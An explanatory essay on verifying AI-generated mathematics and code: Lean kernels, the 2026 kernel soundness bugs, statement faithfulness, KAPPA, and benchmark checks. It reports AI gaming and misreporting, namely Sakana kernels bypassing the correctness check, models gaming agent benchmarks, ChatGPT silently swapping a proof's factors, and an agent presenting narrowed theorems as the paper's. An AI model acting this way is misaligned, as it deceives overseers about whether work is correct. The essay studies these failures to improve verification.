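| lean4lean, file by file | accepted all | about 21:55 |

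The last three programs named there are kernels that can replace Lean's own. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, lean4lean is Carneiro's checker, and con-leche comes with a proof of its own reliability. Five files hit lean4lean's default limit on computing steps but passed once Sutherland raised it. The five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that expresses "full confidence" in the proof. It works through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had set out nine days earlier in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asked whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a fault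 in the kernel.

On the first question, the communities point out that experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's definition. On the second, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, a file that holds the elementary steps as plain data. Two separate tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that the theorem is Mathlib's. On the last question, the statement lists Lean's official kernel, con-leche, a related checker called con-ron, and several more that outside contributors wrote in different programming languages. All of these checkers worked on an export, which cannot run anything, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with them.

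One item was less complete than the statement implies. According to Maier, the runs of Lean's own kernel over the full export had produced no result by the morning of 22 November, and comparator's kernel stages were also unfinished. Little doubt remained, because Lean's kernel had by then accepted every file individually, but Buzzard was still waiting for comparator.

A rewritten proof soon removed any remaining doubt. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that comparator and all six kernels that come with Lean accepted it a day later.

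Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude Code only operated the checkers, so the company's model was not checking its own work. Both mathematicians published their logs and instructions, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the runs without Claude Code.

### What the checking costs

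Proofs that a computer can check can be very long and take a lot of work to write. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed its proof in the 1990s, and in August 2026 Claude translated a proof of it into Lean. Anthropic says the translation took 11 days and is 13 million lines long. According to its technical report, about 10.5 million lines remain without the text that programs generated automatically. Hales says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines.

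Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat code. He tried to compile it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. The machine soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. The code compiled on that machine, and comparator confirmed it. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib.

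So the developer lent the checker the machines needed for the check. Nothing suggests that this affected the outcome, and people with similar machines could repeat the check. Still, if code keeps growing, fewer outsiders will be able to check it without the developer's help.

Much of the effort goes into compiling, when tactics search for the elementary steps, and a reader can skip that search once someone has exported the steps. The exported Riemann proof takes up 61.6 GB, and Sutherland reports that nanoda checked it in about 28 minutes on 80 threads (parallel streams of computation). Con-leche took just over three minutes on 64 threads and needed about 50 GB of memory. The reader also doesn't have to trust whoever compiled the proof, because if the export contains a valid proof of the right statement, it doesn't matter how the file was produced.

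This makes the export a much better certificate than the source code, but De Moura (2026) concedes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the present method of exporting and rechecking does not scale to very large projects. He mentions one with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He wants more compact files and checkers that examine only what has changed since the last run.

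Shorter proofs would also help. Sernau's version of the Riemann proof is about 220 times shorter than the original, although Rubinstein's run with all six kernels still took five hours. The number of lines is a poor guide to checking time, because one line can set off a long computation.

### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

A kernel is a program, so it can contain mistakes. The serious ones are soundness bugs, which let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof makes it possible to prove any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. *Lean4Lean* notes that nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. In July and August 2026, people found several in Lean 4, mostly with the help of AI.

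The first of that summer's fixes came on 22 July. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding the bug using the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only hostile code running alongside the kernel could exploit it, and such code already had more direct ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator.

A more alarming case followed, involving the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that the procedure reaches 1 from every positive starting number, and nobody has found an exception. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof, made with AI assistance and free of placeholders. Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, both accepted it even though it was false.

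Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. The bug posed little risk to honest users, because an earlier stage would have caught the error in ordinary Lean code. The risk was greater for people reading proofs that might be dishonest, since *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) warns that the bug worked even against comparator.

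Nanoda did not share the fault, but it had an unrelated one, which its developers had fixed a week before the report. Kumar's proof got past an old copy of nanoda by using both faults. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's fault. De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps, because the false proof needed two different bugs, but that people must keep both programs up to date.

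The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson was more skeptical in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and he compared stored proofs to a spare car that people tow everywhere, only to find that it won't start. He preferred a design from the 1970s that keeps no record of a proof's steps. The system allows only the basic rules of inference to create a theorem, so anything it labels a theorem has come from those rules.

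Two days after Paulson's post of 30 July, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in security to find more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. These are counterexamples of a sort, but they were deliberate attacks rather than false theorems that mathematicians had believed, so Paulson's remark about real cases may still stand. His comparison also leaves out that the stored steps let outsiders check a closed model's proof with a program they choose, without running any of the code that came with it.

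More fixes followed on 21 August. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) lists further soundness faults, some of which Selsam found with OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda rejected most of the false proofs but accepted one. Some faults were in Lean's memory management and in a library it uses for large numbers, rather than in the kernel's rules. Alpöge's proof was compiled three months later with this corrected version.

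### Checkers that come with a proof

Checking a proof with more kernels reduces the risk that one programmer's mistake will let a false proof through. Lean now ships with four kernels besides its own, and a single command checks a proof with all of them. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, counts 36 checkers in a public collection that tests them against one another. But different programmers can make the same mistake, as the August case suggests, and copied code spreads mistakes too. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because Carneiro had modelled the relevant part on the official kernel.

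The stronger remedy is a checker that has itself been proved never to accept a false theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes one such checker, called con-leche. Breitner first asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler logic as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Con-leche instead relies on a single general proof about the checker, so it has no extra work to do when it checks a particular theorem. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's supervision.

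The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, set theory contains objects that fit the definitions and make all the theorems true. A contradiction cannot be true of any objects, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker's code and also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be faulty, provided that set theory is consistent. De Moura reports that con-leche is also faster than the kernel it checks on, using about 31% fewer instructions to check Mathlib and finishing in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

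The guarantee has two gaps. First, Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a fault in the kernel could have let a flawed proof through. That would require both a mistake in con-leche and a matching fault in the kernel, which is much less likely than either alone. Second, a compiler has to turn con-leche's text into machine instructions, and the compiler may contain bugs. To guard against these, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron, and then proved that the translation follows the same method. A compiler bug could make both versions wrongly accept a theorem only if two unrelated compilers went wrong in the same way.

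A careful checker may also stop without accepting or rejecting a proof. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean on 20 November did this because they could not process one kind of definition in the Riemann proof. A newer version of con-leche could, and it accepted the proof.

This work began partly from a fear that an AI agent, told to prove something hard, might look for a bug in the kernel instead. Breitner calls the concern theoretical and writes that he has not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without an explicit request, only publicity stunts in which someone made an agent look sneaky. Few people are better placed to notice, but he wouldn't know about an exploit that nobody detected. Agents can write exploits when asked, as an OpenAI agent did when it produced two from one of the August bugs. If the checkers are sound, a reader doesn't need to know whether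 an agent tried to exploit a bug, because the checkers would reject an invalid proof.

### Knowing that a theorem holds

Mathematicians can use a valid proof that nobody has read. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they no longer need the assumption. Volunteers did not have to understand why the hypothesis is true when, as Maier describes, they joined Alpöge's code to an existing Lean proof and obtained Robin's inequality, an equivalent statement about the divisors of whole numbers.

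A proof that people can read may be weaker evidence than one a computer has checked. On the day of Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Vakil added a warning about eight hours later because several readers had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

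But a kernel's check doesn't show why the zeros lie where they do, or which steps of the proof would carry over to other functions. Alpöge's theorems cover only one family of the many for which people expect a similar pattern. The lack of explanation hardly mattered for Fermat's Last Theorem, because number theorists had understood and trusted the proof for decades. Buzzard could write that they learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the Lean version. For the Riemann hypothesis, the kernel's check came first, and nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument.

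That order may become common. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that researchers have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, claiming a theorem before they write a proof that others can follow. Even when a written proof accompanies the code, Lean's check of the code does not verify the written proof, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue about OpenAI's result in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*.

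Explaining the Riemann proof is slow work. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to it, written with Claude and two other AI systems in the style of classical number theory. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler claims. It does not yet prove any of the thirteen outright, and it refers the reader to the Lean code for some of what it needs.

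## Whether the proved statement is the announced one

A kernel checks a proof only against a formal statement, so someone has to read that statement and judge whether it means the same thing as the theorem announced in words. This took little time for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had vetted Mathlib's definition before anyone had a proof. Many other theorems have no vetted definition.

### How a formal statement goes wrong

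Buzzard gives an example in the Xena post that set out his four questions. Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as follows: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and if a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. It still compiles, because at that stage Lean checks only that the statement is well formed.

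A mistake that makes the statement unprovable can't do much harm, since a sound kernel will reject every attempted proof. A mistake that makes it easier to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel can then accept a proof of the wrong statement. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) includes a deliberate trap of this kind in a test of its proof-checking software. The intended claim is that there is a single constant C such that a certain variance is at most C/n for every sample size n. If a translator lets C change with n, the claim becomes almost trivial, because anyone can pick a large enough C for each n. The two versions differ only in the order of "there is a C" and "for every n".

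Lean's conventions can also hide a fault in the text being translated. In an example adapted from Bastounis and colleagues, a textbook defines n as the smallest whole number that is not the sum of two whole numbers. No such number exists, since every n equals n + 0. But Lean's library defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. A translator who uses this convention gets n = 0, and Lean will accept proofs about n even though no number satisfies the textbook's definition.

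Bastounis and colleagues derive a general limit from a harder version of this example. No program, even one that could somehow tell which other programs eventually stop, can decide in every case whether such a definition picks out a number. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. The result is correct for a translator that must succeed on every text, including texts built to be undecidable. It doesn't show how often translators go wrong on ordinary mathematics, and a human translator would presumably face the same limit.

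In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues collect replies from Lean users, who found serious problems. Meta had reported that it formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the system had proved exactly the results that Mathlib already contained. Meta had checked its translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems.

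### How much a reader has to read

How hard it is to compare statements depends mainly on the definitions behind them. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The final statement takes only a few lines, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines affect the statement's meaning. They contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that are mostly still missing from Mathlib.

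Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully. He thought by far the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. The theorem is that every finite simple group appears on the list, so if someone had misdefined a sporadic group, the real one would probably be missing, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal the mistake, so a reader with limited time should look first for definitions that are too broad.

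An unproved conjecture has no proof to serve as evidence. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize problems, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. If one of its definitions is wrong, people will have to find the mistake by reading the code or trying to prove simple facts that should follow from that definition.

### OpenAI's October papers

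OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October release, mentions protocols for revising and citing the papers. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in the original 722 papers. For around 38 of these, or about one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code proves the papers' headline results. The company presented the code as accompanying the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some of the formalisations were incomplete. But a reader who sees a paper alongside Lean code that compiles could easily conclude that a computer has checked the headline result. In paper 194, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers an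 impressive achievement but not the conjecture. Another reader, who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026), believes that the code for the document on the homotopy hypothesis has the same fault.

We also can't assume that the remaining 250 or so statements all match their papers. Buzzard writes that nobody had yet run his tests systematically on the release, although he had no reason to expect failures.

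OpenAI withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. A referee can miss such an error in a long proof, but Lean's kernel would reject it. The withdrawals don't give an error rate for the roughly 400 papers without code, because they count only mistakes that someone has already noticed.

### The Yang–Mills review

The most thorough comparison of a formal statement with an announced one concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the force that binds quarks. Proving that this theory exists as a mathematical object is one half of a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI took its proof, unsolicited, to a committee of five experts: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had co-written the official description of the prize problem. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, the Santa Barbara physics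 institute where Gross works, describes the existence of Yang–Mills theory as one part of a larger AI result about the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and most of the forces between them.

On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. They were not rereading the proof line by line. In their fourth statement, of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues explain that a computer determines whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the announced theorem.

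The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee then formulated stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them.

Existence theorems are especially easy to state too weakly. Such a theorem asserts that some object has every property on a list, and if the list is too short, the wrong object may qualify. Suppose someone announces a new prime number but publishes a formal theorem that only requires the number to be odd. The proof may be valid, but 9 would also satisfy the theorem. A checker can fix this by adding the missing requirement and testing the published number against it. If the number passes, the announcement was right and only the formal statement was too weak. The Yang–Mills submission ended in the same position, on a much harder question. In quantum field theory,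 a theory whose particles never interact can satisfy many of the general requirements, so a good test has to include conditions that single out Yang–Mills theory. Writing those conditions takes knowledge of both physics and Lean.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. This does not affect the theorem, and checking the proof with a kernel would not have revealed it.

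Outsiders could not see the proof while the committee worked, and mathematicians objected. The journalist Lausson (2026) reported on 5 November, in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, that the committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week and that the 1,147 pages of prose would come later. Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026) reported that the release began on 10 November with part of the material still missing.

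Douglas and colleagues defend a short, fixed delay because readers then get a result with an account of what it does and does not establish. Their own experience supports this, since an early reader of the Lean file might have mistaken the weak theorem for the real one. But the delay also meant that only a few people could look for the weakness. The committee accepted that it should not set the policy it applies, and proposed an open discussion under a professional society. Until that discussion takes place, it will not hold anything back. On 25 November it released all the OpenAI material it still held, marked each item as unassessed and included the problems it already knew of. This seems a reasonable compromise if readers notice the label.

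### A proved theorem with a different proof on paper

When the formal and announced statements match, the theorem is proved. Readers may still want to know whether the argument in the accompanying paper is right, which the kernel has not checked.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result illustrates both questions. OpenAI's short summary is that fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company's more exact claim that it established statements C and D of the official prize problem. That problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one settles it. Statements C and D allow an outside force to act on the fluid, so they do not cover the case without one.

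Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they argue that Lean has not checked the paper's written proof. A reader might infer that it has, because OpenAI describes its repository as formalising the paper's results. On their account, an AI system producing such code starts with a correct formal statement and a written proof, then keeps revising a Lean proof until the kernel accepts it. If a step in the written proof fails, the system can replace it with another, and the kernel will have no record of the change.

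They demonstrate this with a school-level claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the expression is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a proof that compiles. The compiled proof therefore doesn't support the original argument.

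They found a milder mismatch in the Navier–Stokes paper. Lemma 8.6 is about undoing a derivative in one fixed direction, for periodic functions of two variables. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the result using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker than the lemma.

The difference comes from an infinite sum. Both proofs break the input into waves of different frequencies k. Each extra derivative of the input makes the high-frequency terms smaller by another factor of k, and undoing the derivative loses one such factor. The terms therefore shrink like 1/k³ with four extra derivatives and like 1/k⁴ with five. In two dimensions, roughly k waves have frequency close to k, so in the paper's version they contribute about k × 1/k³ = 1/k² together. These contributions have a finite sum, so four derivatives are enough. The paper's step is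 sound, at least given its earlier bound on the factor lost in undoing the derivative, and the fifth derivative in the Lean proof only makes the sum converge faster.

The second mismatch is larger. The paper's argument that two solutions must coincide includes a bound on a term involving pressure. The Lean proof uses a different method and obtains a different bound, which also depends on how fast the difference between the two solutions varies in space. Neither bound follows directly from the other. The Lean proof also does not use a theorem that the paper cites.

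Bastounis and colleagues show that the kernel's acceptance of the Lean proof does not establish that the written proof is correct. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and their examples give little reason to think so. A mathematician who cites Lemma 8.6 with m + 4 derivatives is therefore relying on the paper alone, while one who cites only the final theorem can rely on Lean. They point out that translating the Lean proof back into prose would not remove the problem, because someone would then have to check the translation.

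AI can help find the mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed ChatGPT to Lemma 8.6, it identified the missing derivative in under three and a half minutes. They still describe the manual confirmation as delicate and very time-consuming.

Some mathematicians want more than a correct theorem. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow, writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that his belief is an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself. That description is fair for most readers, who have neither read the formal statement nor run a kernel, but too strong for someone who has done both and so has checked something.

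### Proofs that exist only in prose

Without a formal proof, someone has to check the argument itself. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points in the plane. The conjecture goes back to a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946: given n points, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A square grid with unit spacing has slightly fewer than 2n such pairs. Other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. The disproof had to cover arrangements with ever more points, since a single arrangement cannot refute a conjecture about growth, so a checker had to follow a general argument.

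Nine mathematicians, among them Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, verified the proof and published a companion paper on the same day as the result. They had therefore seen the proof before the public did, and OpenAI hosted their paper on its own site. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities*, a memo from an organisation that campaigns for limits on AI development, quotes one of them as saying that they would have recommended the paper containing the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". A signed verification by nine specialists gives about as much assurance as a prose proof can get, and much more than an ordinary journal paper receives. But few results attract nine specialists, and no company could arrange the same treatment for 400 papers at once.

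Two statisticians at Purdue University, She and Wang, have tried to automate part of the work. Their software, KAPPA, uses AI agents to translate a paper's own proofs into Lean and is designed to avoid the silent repairs that Bastounis and colleagues describe. One agent drafts the formal statement and a separate proof obligation for each step of the written proof. Another compares the draft with the paper before anyone tries to prove it, and the software records a fingerprint of the approved statement so that nobody can change it unnoticed. A third agent then tries to prove each step by the paper's route. If the paper gives no valid reason for a step, the agent must leave a gap instead of proving the step another way. A suspected error counts only after another agent has confirmed it, preferably with a counterexample that Lean accepts.

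A demonstration paper contains the lemma that x² is at least x for every real number x. Its proof claims that x and x − 1 always have the same sign. KAPPA stopped at that claim, and then refuted the lemma with the counterexample x = 1/2.

The more serious test used three published statistics papers whose errors had already led to public corrections. KAPPA received the uncorrected versions, with no network access. In each paper it found the published error at the step that the correction names:

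- One paper used e-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis and should average at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. The paper's authors had claimed that this holds whenever a researcher decides to stop collecting data. KAPPA built a counterexample from a single coin toss, in which the average is 5/4.
- Another had a true main theorem but used an inequality in the wrong direction. KAPPA suggested a repair that She and Wang confirmed by hand and found shorter than the published one.
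- The third, on a method of random sampling called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, described a corollary as a direct consequence of a theorem. KAPPA proved that one of the theorem's conditions fails when a parameter lies between 2 and about 2.585. The authors had given the same range in a correction seven years after the paper.

KAPPA reported nine further problems in the first two papers, mostly missing conditions in extreme cases, and She and Wang confirmed all of them. The first-round checks each took two to three hours and cost $36 to $65.

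These results are impressive, but they come from three papers that She and Wang chose knowing the corrections, and Mathlib covers most of the mathematics in them. The models may have seen two of the corrections in training. The third appeared after their training data ended, so they could not have seen it, but She and Wang limited that check to results around the known error. At an average of $46 per paper, running KAPPA on all 722 of OpenAI's papers would cost about $33,000. Many of those papers use mathematics that Mathlib lacks, so KAPPA would probably leave much of the work unfinished.

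She and Wang also gave the three papers directly to Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger of the models that KAPPA uses. In one trial it worked as an agent with Lean, and in the other it answered in a chat without tools. The papers contain 23 results:

| Method | Results classified correctly | Backed by an unconditional Lean proof of the paper's statement | Resting on a hidden assumption, a narrowed statement or no Lean file |
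|---|---|---|---|
| KAPPA | 23 | 15 | 0 |
| Model as an agent with Lean | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Model in a chat | 21 | 0 | 13 |

The chat judged the results nearly as well as KAPPA without running Lean, but readers would have to trust its verdicts or redo the work. KAPPA's Lean files let readers confirm most verdicts later without a language model. Some of the agent's six doubtful verdicts have the same problem as OpenAI's 38 theorems, in that the model proved a narrower statement than the paper's and presented it as the paper's.

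KAPPA's comparison of statements still relies on AI reviewers, as Meta's did. The reviewers caught real faults, including a false assumption in one draft that would have made the main theorem vacuous. But She and Wang leave the last step to people, and the software prints the main formal statements next to their places in the paper so that the authors can compare them. Reading a page of statements takes far less work than refereeing the appendix. For one theorem, the software also prompts someone to confirm that the random process in the statement exists, because otherwise the theorem would apply to nothing.

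An expert who can follow every line of a proof may still not get what they wanted from it. Henry Yuen had worked on a problem about playing many copies of a quantum game at once, and OpenAI's proof began where Yuen's paper had stopped. Yuen guesses in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that checking the calculations might take an afternoon. Checking them would still not explain why anyone would have tried this approach, or what else it could prove.

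### What a correct theorem means in practice

Someone may also have to work out what a theorem changes outside mathematics. Suppose a closed model proved that a new method factors large numbers in fewer steps than any known one. Some encryption is secure only as long as factoring stays hard, so the news would cause alarm. A kernel could confirm the theorem, but not whether anyone's messages were at risk. The new method might need fewer steps than the old ones only for numbers far larger than any in use, as with the "galactic" methods for multiplying matrices. Cryptographers would have to estimate how many operations it needs at the sizes in use, and that estimate would also have to be checked.

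## Constructions, programs and deciphered texts

A checker can test some outputs by computing with them, so these outputs need no proof. Mathematicians often want an object that scores as high as possible on some measure, such as a dense packing or a graph with many edges. Anyone can compute the score of a candidate once it has been found.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for such objects. A Gemini model writes programs, an evaluator scores what they produce, and the model reworks the highest-scoring programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner explain that the user typically supplies the evaluator.

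*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes the standard task of placing n circles in a unit square to maximise the sum of their radii. The answer is a list of centres and radii. A checker confirms that no circle crosses a side and that the centres of any two circles are at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. For 26 circles, that takes 104 comparisons with the sides and 325 between pairs, which a laptop finishes almost instantly.

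Suppose a circle of radius 0.29 is placed in the lower left corner of a unit square, with its centre at (0.29, 0.29), and an equal one in the upper right, with its centre at (0.71, 0.71). The centres are about 0.594 apart, which is more than the sum of their radii, 0.58, so the circles fit and a score of 0.58 is possible. The check doesn't show whether another arrangement would score higher.

Finding that out requires reasoning about every arrangement at once. Each centre is at least its own radius from every side. If the radii add up to s, the centres are therefore at most 1 − s apart both horizontally and vertically, and so at most √2 × (1 − s) apart in all. They must also be at least s apart. Both conditions can hold only if s is at most 2 − √2, or about 0.5858, so 0.58 was slightly below the best score. With more circles such arguments get much harder, and a record may be only the best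 packing anyone has found, which means, in the terms used earlier, that its score is proved but its optimality is not yet refuted.

Rounding can cause errors in even this simple check. Radii of 0.293, with centres at (0.293, 0.293) and (0.707, 0.707), give a score of 0.586, which is above the maximum. The circles overlap by about 0.0005, so a checker that ignored overlaps smaller than 0.001 would accept this impossible score as a record. Treating the published decimals as exact numbers avoids the mistake.

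*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) concludes that a reliable evaluator gives strong grounds for accepting results like AlphaEvolve's, but only in fields that have evaluators. For a packing, outsiders can write their own evaluator from the definition instead of relying on the developer's. Programs are harder to check because usually nobody can write a short test that covers everything a program should do.

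### Programs and untested inputs

Programmers mostly check programs with test suites, which are collections of inputs with known correct outputs. Suppose a program labels a year a leap year whenever it is divisible by 4. The program would pass a suite containing every year from 1901 to 2099, but it is wrong about 1900 and 2100.

Trying every input is rarely possible. A function of two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them each second would need almost 600 years.

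Random tests can support a statistical claim instead. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 random tests and a 5% chance of passing 3,000. After 3,000 passes, a reader can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, as long as later inputs come from the same mix as the tests. That condition fails when an attacker searches for inputs that break the program.

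It also matters whether the producer could see or guess the tests, because a program could then store the expected answers. A test suite therefore lacks the soundness of Freivalds' test. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks used to score AI agents and found that frontier models could game the tests in 16% of them.

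### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels. These are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips, and are unrelated to Lean's kernel. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The median speed-up was only 1.52x on the 186 tasks, out of 250, that Sakana counted as successes.

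Sakana had released the kernels, so outsiders could run and read them. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, describes what they found. One user measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI noticed that the code was subtly wrong and that two benchmark runs had given very different results. Another reader found that some kernels had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to bypass the correctness check. Sakana admitted this and apologised in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, and promised to revise its paper.

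Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the task set Sakana had used, describes one such trick. The evaluation runs a trusted program, which leaves the right answer in the chip's memory. It then runs the new kernel and reads the result from the same place. A kernel that does nothing passes because the old answer is still there, and it finishes very quickly. Other kernels called an existing library instead of doing the calculation themselves, or contained new code that never ran.

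An outsider who has the code can guard against the memory trick by filling the output area with nonsense before each run. Without the code, an outsider can still compare a claimed time with the limits of the hardware. If a kernel has to read 8 gigabytes from memory and the chip can read 2,000 gigabytes a second, the job takes at least 4 milliseconds, so a claim of 1 millisecond must be wrong. But this check catches only impossible speeds. A false speed-up of 1.5 times would probably look ordinary in a table, and if Sakana had published only the table, readers would have had no code to search for the flaw.

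### Game code rebuilt from the finished program

A much stronger check is possible when the right program already exists. Companies sell games as binaries, files of machine instructions that a compiler produces from readable source code. Hobbyists have long tried to recover source code from binaries, a process called decompilation. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains the strictest form, "matching" decompilation, in which the new source code, built with the original compiler and settings, must produce a file that matches the original byte for byte.

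If the files match, the new source compiles to the same instructions as the old program. The two programs therefore behave the same way on every input, which a test suite cannot guarantee because it covers only the inputs someone has tried. Anyone with the game and the right compiler can repeat the comparison.

Matching is a sound test of whether code behaves like the original, but different source code can compile to the same bytes, so the variable names and comments may be nothing like what the original programmers wrote. Matching code also reproduces any bugs in the original. A mismatch proves little, because two versions of a function can behave identically while storing intermediate values in different places, so the test rejects some correct code.

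Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes a project that lacked such a test. His team set AI agents to rebuild a first-person shooter, and within a month the agents had decompiled about 80% of it. The game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, but the code was "semantically wrong". The agents had used wrong data types, invented some logic, and removed other logic that they considered unnecessary. Another agent reviewed the work but accepted deviations because the first agents had justified them in their comments. When an AI critic reviews a closed model's code, it might help to delete the comments first.

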